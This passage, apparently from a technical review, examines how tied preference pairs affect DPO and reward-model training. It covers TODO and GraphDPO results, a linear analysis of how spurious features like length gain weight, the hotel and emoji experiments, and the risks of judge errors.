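| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.3 → 76.9 | 77.5 → 77.9 | 5.73 → 5.91 | 5.69 → 5.78 |

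Ties lowered the accuracy of ordinary DPO on both datasets, as they had lowered its translation and summary scores. With TODO, accuracy fell on UltraFeedback but rose on the Arena data at all three values of α. The MT Bench score rose in all six cases. No single change in accuracy is much larger than the standard error of about one point, and MT Bench has only 80 questions. Still, the direction is consistent, and the gains do not come from a larger training set, because the ties replaced clear pairs.

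The Arena data also weaken the claim that TODO outperforms DPO even without ties. With no ties, DPO was more accurate than TODO at two of the three thresholds and about equal at the third. On UltraFeedback without ties, DPO's MT Bench score of 5.94 was higher than any of TODO's.

KTO and SimPO are two other alternatives to DPO. SimPO had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback without ties, at 77.8 per cent. When the data included ties, TODO beat KTO and SimPO on both datasets and both measures, though its lead over SimPO in UltraFeedback accuracy was less than 0.1 points.

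The researchers suggest that TODO gains from ties because the policy can learn the content and format of both responses at once. Their gradient formula does not support this, because the update on a tied pair never pushes up the likelihood of both responses. The restraining effect seen in translation is a more plausible explanation. It fits their training curves, where margins grew more slowly as the share of ties rose, under both DPO and TODO.

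### Leaving ties out of a ranking

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, presents GraphDPO, a later method that keeps both tied responses but does not train on the tie itself. GraphDPO sorts several responses to each prompt into layers by quality, and responses with the same score share a layer. It trains the policy to prefer responses in higher layers to those in lower ones, and comparisons within a layer add nothing to the loss.

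Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, five of them correct. GraphDPO uses the 15 pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect solution, and ignores the 13 pairs in which both are correct or both are incorrect. A method that needs a full ranking would have to order those 13 pairs arbitrarily. The GraphDPO paper reports better results than pairwise and full-ranking methods on reasoning and programming tasks, and attributes part of the improvement to avoiding the spurious gradients that come from ordering equal responses.

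This agrees with the finding that the harm comes from picking arbitrary winners. It does not test whether pulling tied responses towards equal rewards helps further, because GraphDPO applies no loss between tied responses and their rewards can still move apart. The difference matters most when all eight solutions are correct, because GraphDPO then gets no training signal from the problem, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately took their GSM8K ties from such problems. Training GraphDPO with and without an added tie loss inside each layer would show which choice is better.

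## Can tied pairs teach a model to ignore irrelevant features?

Most of the tests so far used data similar to the training data, where a model can score well by relying on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such a feature stops predicting the label. It concludes that DPO and reward models put weight on spurious features even when the labels are correct and the data is unlimited, and that adding balanced ties, a method it calls tie training, reduces this weight.

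### Why correct labels can still reward length

Moya and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. With only two features, quality and length, the margin on a pair is

m = a × (quality gap) + b × (length gap),

where each gap is the winner's value minus the loser's. Length is spurious, so the ideal value of b is zero.

Their analysis replaces the DPO loss with an approximation that is accurate for small margins. It is equivalent to

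−log σ(m) ≈ (m − 2)²/8 + a constant.

In this approximation, every clear pair pulls its margin towards 2, whether the winner is slightly or much better. Suppose that judges always pick the better response. In half of the pairs, the winner is one unit better and one unit longer. In the other half, it is two units better and equally long. With weight a on quality and b on length, both margins equal 2 if a + b = 2 and 2a = 2, so a = 1 and b = 1. No judge chose a response for its length, but length gets as much weight as quality because it makes up for the smaller quality difference in the first kind of pair.

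For any mix of clear pairs, with q for the quality gap, ℓ for the length gap and E for an average over the pairs, the weight on length is

b = 2 × [E(q²) E(ℓ) − E(qℓ) E(q)] / [E(q²) E(ℓ²) − E(qℓ)²].

The two terms in the upper bracket correspond to the two ways length gains weight. The first is mean bias, where winners are longer than losers on average. The second is correlation between the length gap and the quality gap, which can give length a weight even without mean bias. For example, suppose half of the winners are one unit better and one unit longer, while the rest are two units better and one unit shorter. The average length gap is zero, but the solution is a = 4/3 and b = 2/3, because the longer winners have the smaller lead in quality.

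The two terms can also cancel, for example when the average length gap is proportional to the quality gap, or when every winner leads by the same amount in quality. This is why the spurious weight in the theorem is only "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero outside a set of exceptional cases.

One of those exceptions is the standard assumption that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that only quality affects their choices. Under this assumption, a reward with no weight on length predicts every choice probability exactly, so with unlimited data the DPO loss is lowest at b = 0. Length keeps its weight if judges behave differently, for instance by always being right, and it can keep its weight if the model cannot measure quality well or training stops early. Whatever the judges are like, the first update raises the weight on length in proportion to the average length gap. In one simulation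 with Bradley-Terry judges, the spurious weights rose above the predicted value and then fell slowly, but they were still above it after 15,000 updates.

A weight on length does no harm as long as length tracks quality. Moya and colleagues split the error on new data into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The other comes from the change in the correlation between length and quality, and more pairs of the same kind do not reduce it. If quality and length have equal weight (a = b = 1), a response that is one unit better but two units shorter gets a margin of 1 − 2 = −1, so the model picks the worse response no matter how much data it was trained on.

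### How a tie shrinks the weight

The training data can also include tied pairs, with balanced labels, whose responses are equally good but differ in length. For a small margin m, the loss on such a pair is approximately m²/8 plus a constant, so training pulls the margin towards 0 instead of 2. Because the quality gap is zero, the margin equals b times the length gap, and training can shrink it only by shrinking b.

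The table shows the weights that minimise the approximate loss when ties join the first example, in which a and b were both 1.

| Share of ties | Ties differ by one unit of length: b (length) / a (quality) | Ties differ by two units: b / a |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.62 / 1.08 | 0.29 / 1.14 |
| 33% | 0.44 / 1.11 | 0.17 / 1.17 |
| 50% | 0.29 / 1.14 | 0.09 / 1.18 |

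The weight on quality rises slightly because quality must now account for more of the margin on the clear pairs. When one-third of the pairs are ties that differ by one unit, the response that is one unit better and two units shorter gets a margin of 1.11 − 0.89 = 0.22, so the model ranks it correctly. Training only on ties would bring b to zero, but the model wouldn't learn to favour quality either.

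Moya and colleagues derive a general limit for the case in which the spurious features vary equally and independently. If f is the share of ties, and R is the average squared spurious difference in the ties divided by that in the clear pairs, then the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most

1 / (1 + R × f/(1 − f)).

With R = 5, this gives 64 per cent when 10 per cent of the training pairs are ties, 32 per cent when 30 per cent are, and 17 per cent when half are. Larger contrasts therefore have the same effect as more ties. The developer doesn't need to know which features are spurious, because the pull acts on every feature that differs between the tied responses.

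### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the model's features are fixed and that training changes only their weights. Fine-tuning a language model can also change the features.

Moya and colleagues also assume that margins stay well below 1, which they call the local regime. Their approximation replaces σ(m) with ½ + m/4. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 but reaches 0.12 at a margin of 2, so the approximation is inaccurate for the two-feature example, where the margins are 2. With the exact loss and judges who are always right, the weights would grow without limit, but under gradient descent their ratio would still approach 1 to 1. If judges were right 60 per cent of the time on both kinds of pair, the exact solution would have weights of 0.20 on each feature and margins of 0.41, which are within the local regime.

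The result about ties also assumes stability, meaning that adding ties does not strengthen the clear pairs' combined pull towards spurious features. For the approximate loss, this always holds when there is one spurious feature and the ties are exact. The clear pairs' loss is lowest at some value of b and the ties' loss is lowest at zero, so their sum is lowest between the two.

When there are several spurious features, training on a tie can reduce the weight on one and raise the weight on another. For example, a model might give length a weight of 2 and formatting a weight of 1. If response A in a tied pair is one unit longer than B but has three units less formatting, the model's margin for A is 2 − 3 = −1. Training raises this margin towards zero by lowering the formatting weight and raising the length weight. The stability assumption excludes sets of ties in which such side effects outweigh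 the benefit.

### Tests on linear models and a small network

Moya and colleagues first tested models for which the linear assumption holds, with five quality features and five spurious ones. They used 8,000 training pairs and ties with R = 5. The spurious weights shrank as the formula predicts, to about a third with 30 per cent ties. When margins grew beyond the local regime, the formula for clear pairs underestimated the spurious weights, but correcting for the loss's changing curvature made the predictions match again.

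Another linear test compared the quality weights with those of a model trained without any spurious features. Adding ties reduced the distance between the two to about a fifth of what it was with clear pairs alone, so tie training does more than shrink all the weights together. The result was similar when the tied responses differed slightly in quality, as long as this difference was small compared with their difference in spurious features.

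The next test used a small neural network and inputs in which a fixed random network had mixed the quality and spurious features. The researchers measured accuracy on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. With clear pairs alone, accuracy was about 25 per cent, well below chance, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25 per cent of the training set, accuracy reached about 70 per cent once the set contained 32,000 pairs. Ties had little effect on accuracy when the training set was small.

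The network still relied on spurious features after training with tied pairs. Its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher when those features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. The gap was 70 points when the network trained on clear pairs alone.

Two details of this experiment limit how far its results apply to other data. First, the spurious features included a shortcut that tracked quality very precisely, while each of the ten quality features contained noise as large as the variation in quality. Relying on the shortcut was therefore the best way to predict the labels, which is enough to explain why more clear pairs did not help. Second, the two items in each tied pair had the same quality features, but every spurious feature had the opposite sign. The final test reversed the correlation in the same way, so training had already covered the exact change it measured.

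### The hotel experiment

In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) generated descriptions of hotels and used DPO to train the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two for a user. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. The spurious features were its street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, these had a correlation of 0.99 with the true value.

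Each tie was a pair of hotels with nearly the same value and a random label. In high-contrast ties, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best setting of every spurious feature and the other got the worst. In low-contrast ties, the spurious features followed the true value as usual, so two hotels of similar value also had similar spurious features. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

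| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Clear pairs and low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Clear pairs and high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy by 22 points when the correlation was reversed and left it unchanged on data like the training set, so an ordinary test set would not have shown the benefit.

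Even with these ties, the model was less accurate on both changed datasets than on the original one, so it probably still gave some weight to the spurious features. Surprisingly, accuracy was higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed, but a small weight on these features could explain this. When the correlation is reversed, they reduce every margin in a regular way, which leaves most pairs in the right order. Removing the correlation makes them add random noise, which can flip the order of hotels that are close in value.

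Thornley and colleagues put the share of ties at 30 per cent, but this figure is slightly uncertain. The paper gives the mixing parameter as 0.3, but elsewhere it uses that parameter for the share of clear pairs, which would make 70 per cent of the data ties.

### Did the extra data help?

The models trained with ties were also trained on all the clear pairs, so they had more data and probably more updates, which could explain some of the improvement.

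Thornley and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that ties help only by adding data. Extra clear pairs did not help the neural network, even when the training set grew 64-fold. Both kinds of tie also added the same amount of data, yet accuracy under reversal was 87 per cent with high-contrast ties and 77 per cent with low-contrast ties.

The second reason is strong evidence that contrast matters, but it accounts for only 10 of the 22 points gained. The other 12 or so came with ties between hotels that hardly differed in their spurious features, which should have had little effect according to the theory. When the correlation was removed, low-contrast ties did almost as well as high-contrast ones. Their remaining contrast may have been enough to help, the random labels may have acted as general regularisation by limiting all the margins, or the additional updates may have mattered. The neural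 network experiment provides little evidence here because it was designed with a shortcut that made additional clear pairs useless. Adding the same number of clear pairs to the hotel data instead would show how much of the gain came from ties.

### Choosing the most useful ties

If contrast matters this much, a few well-chosen ties might help as much as many. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues study which ties to choose from a large pool when only some can be included. They first train a model on clear pairs and use it to score the ties. Then they return to the original starting point and train a new model on the clear pairs and the selected ties.

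Their first method estimates each tie's influence, which is how much a small amount of training on that tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features. Influence is the product of two factors. The first is how strongly the tie changes the model, which grows with the size of its current margin. The second is how well the direction of that change matches the one that would reduce reliance, after accounting for how the clear pairs limit the change. If the match is poor enough, training on the tie increases reliance. For small amounts of training, the influences add up, so the best set is the ties with the highest influence. However, the ranking doesn't account for the fact that if two ties correct the same error, the second becomes less useful once the model has learned from the first.

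Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of computation. It requires a gradient for every tie, an estimate of the curvature of the loss, and a separate set of ties for measuring reliance. The second method requires only the model's margins. It selects the ties with the largest absolute margins, which are the pairs of equally good responses that the model currently scores furthest apart. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best choice on average for a method that uses only margins, if the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the clear pairs.

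Both methods were tested on data with the spurious correlation reversed. In linear models, 100 ties selected by margin worked as well as about 300 random ones. In a small neural network, 500 ties selected by either method gave accuracy about 7.5 points higher than 500 random ties did. Their accuracy was also higher than with 1,500 random ties.

The language-model tests again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The hotel task resembled the earlier one, but each tie paired a winning hotel with a copy whose seven spurious fields came from another hotel. The other task used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels, and the safe response always won. The researchers added emojis to the responses so that the safe one usually had more than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without emojis.

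| Selection of 500 ties | Hotels, correlation reversed | Emojis, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest absolute margin | 92.1% | 68.4% |

Selecting by margin also beat 750 random ties with only 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis. Influence scores, which take more compute, performed about the same as margin on hotels and worse on emojis. Both rows of the table used the same number of added pairs, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences of 17.5 and 9.1 points. The advantage of selecting by margin disappears as the selection approaches the whole pool.

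A large margin on a supposed tie may mean that the model overvalues a spurious feature, but it may also reflect a real difference in quality. Selecting human-judged ties by margin would therefore tend to pick out the mislabelled ones, and training on them would teach the model to ignore real differences in quality. These tasks largely avoid that risk because removing emojis from a response hardly ever makes it better or worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often the problem would occur in practice.

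### Where the ties could come from

The simplest way to get tied pairs is to let judges call a tie, so the developer can keep pairs they would otherwise discard. Another is to pair a response with a rewrite that differs in style but not in quality. Thornley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to change many things about a response, then having people or AI judges confirm that the rewrite is equally good. If the developer is concerned about a particular feature, such as length, the rewrite can target that feature.

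Moya and colleagues also suggest building tied pairs from responses to other prompts. Two recipes are equally useless as answers to a question about prime numbers, even if one is longer and better formatted. Such pairs are easy to make and vary in many ways. But a language model could learn to ignore length when both responses are irrelevant and still prefer longer responses when both are relevant, because it does not have to give length the same weight in both cases.

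RRM, a related method from 2025, adds "neutral" pairs to the training data for reward models. It gives these pairs a soft label, while tie training picks a random winner for each tie and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. On average, the two treatments have the same effect. The methods were designed for different models, though the theory of tie training also covers reward models. Moya and colleagues say that RRM keeps many of its added pairs even after filtering, and the extra computation this requires was one reason for their work on selection.

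### What happens when the judge is wrong

The most serious practical difficulty is confirming that two responses are equally good. Small errors do little damage if they are random, so that the slightly better response is as likely to be the longer one as the shorter one. In the linear test with near-ties, such errors only slightly reduced the weight on quality. The evidence from neural networks is less clear, because Thornley and colleagues say they used near-ties, but the settings listed in the paper describe pairs with identical quality features.

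Labelling errors that depend on the spurious feature are worse. Suppose a judge treats one extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality. It will call two responses tied when one is longer by a unit and the other is better by 0.2. If a is the model's weight on quality and b is its weight on length, the margin on this pair is zero when b = 0.2a. Training on such ties therefore moves b towards 0.2a, the judge's mistaken trade-off, instead of towards zero.

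This still does less harm than forcing a choice. If the same judge had to choose between two equally good responses, the longer one would always win. Each of those labels would push up the weight on length as strongly as a label on a clear pair, and 0.2a would no longer be the limit. A developer could also use a slower, more careful judge only to confirm ties. The ties would then correct for features that mislead only the quick judge, but not for a bias that both judges share.

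### Slight preferences and opposed preferences

Anyone who can recognise a near-tie might look more closely to find which response is slightly better, then train on that preference. Accurate labels would contain all the information in a tie, plus a little about quality. If the better response were longer in half the pairs, training would push for and against length equally, as it does with random labels.

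Thornley and colleagues reply that slight preferences balance less well, because the better response will still tend to have more of the spurious feature. Suppose the responses in each pair differ in length by one unit, and the better one is longer in 55 per cent of pairs. At a margin of zero, each label pushes the model with a strength of 0.5, so the average push towards length is 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.05. With balanced labels it is zero. Choosing pairs that are even closer in quality reduces this push, but it also reduces what the model learns about quality from each label. Slight preferences also take more work to collect, and a judge with even a small bias towards length is most likely to make mistakes on these pairs. Perfectly accurate slight preferences could work about as well as ties, so the case for ties is that they are easier to label and less prone to labelling errors.

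Developers could also collect opposed preferences, in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. For example, a short correct answer might be preferred to a long wrong one. Opposed preferences correct the model faster than ties. If the model favours the longer response by a margin of 0.5, an opposed preference pushes against it with a strength of 0.62 and a tie with an average strength of 0.12. At a margin of 4, the strengths are 0.98 and 0.48. Thornley and colleagues argue that ties nearly match opposed preferences when the spurious weight is large. This is true if the data includes each tie in both orders, but each tie then uses two training examples instead of one.

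A tie stops pulling on the model when the margin reaches zero. An opposed preference still pushes with a strength of 0.5 at that point, so too many of them could make the model prefer short responses for being short. Opposed preferences also require the developer to name and measure the feature in advance, whereas ties can reduce the weight on features that nobody has thought of. For a known problem such as length, a mixture may work best, with opposed preferences to correct a large bias quickly and ties to keep it from reversing. None of the experiments compared ties with either alternative.

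### How far the results reach

All the language-model results come from one model with a billion parameters, on tasks where the researchers controlled the spurious features. In the hotel task, these features belong to the options in the prompt, while length bias and flattery concern the model's own responses. The emoji task is closer to those biases because it uses real response pairs, but its spurious feature is artificial and a program can remove it without changing the content. Moya and colleagues used such tasks so that they could reverse a correlation without changing quality, which is rarely possible with natural data.

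The reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on graded labels provide weak evidence from more natural text. Labelling ties 0.5 helped those models on RewardBench but barely helped on held-out pairs from the training collection. Reduced reliance on spurious features would produce this pattern, but so would less noise in the labels. The study did not measure how much the models relied on length or any other particular feature.
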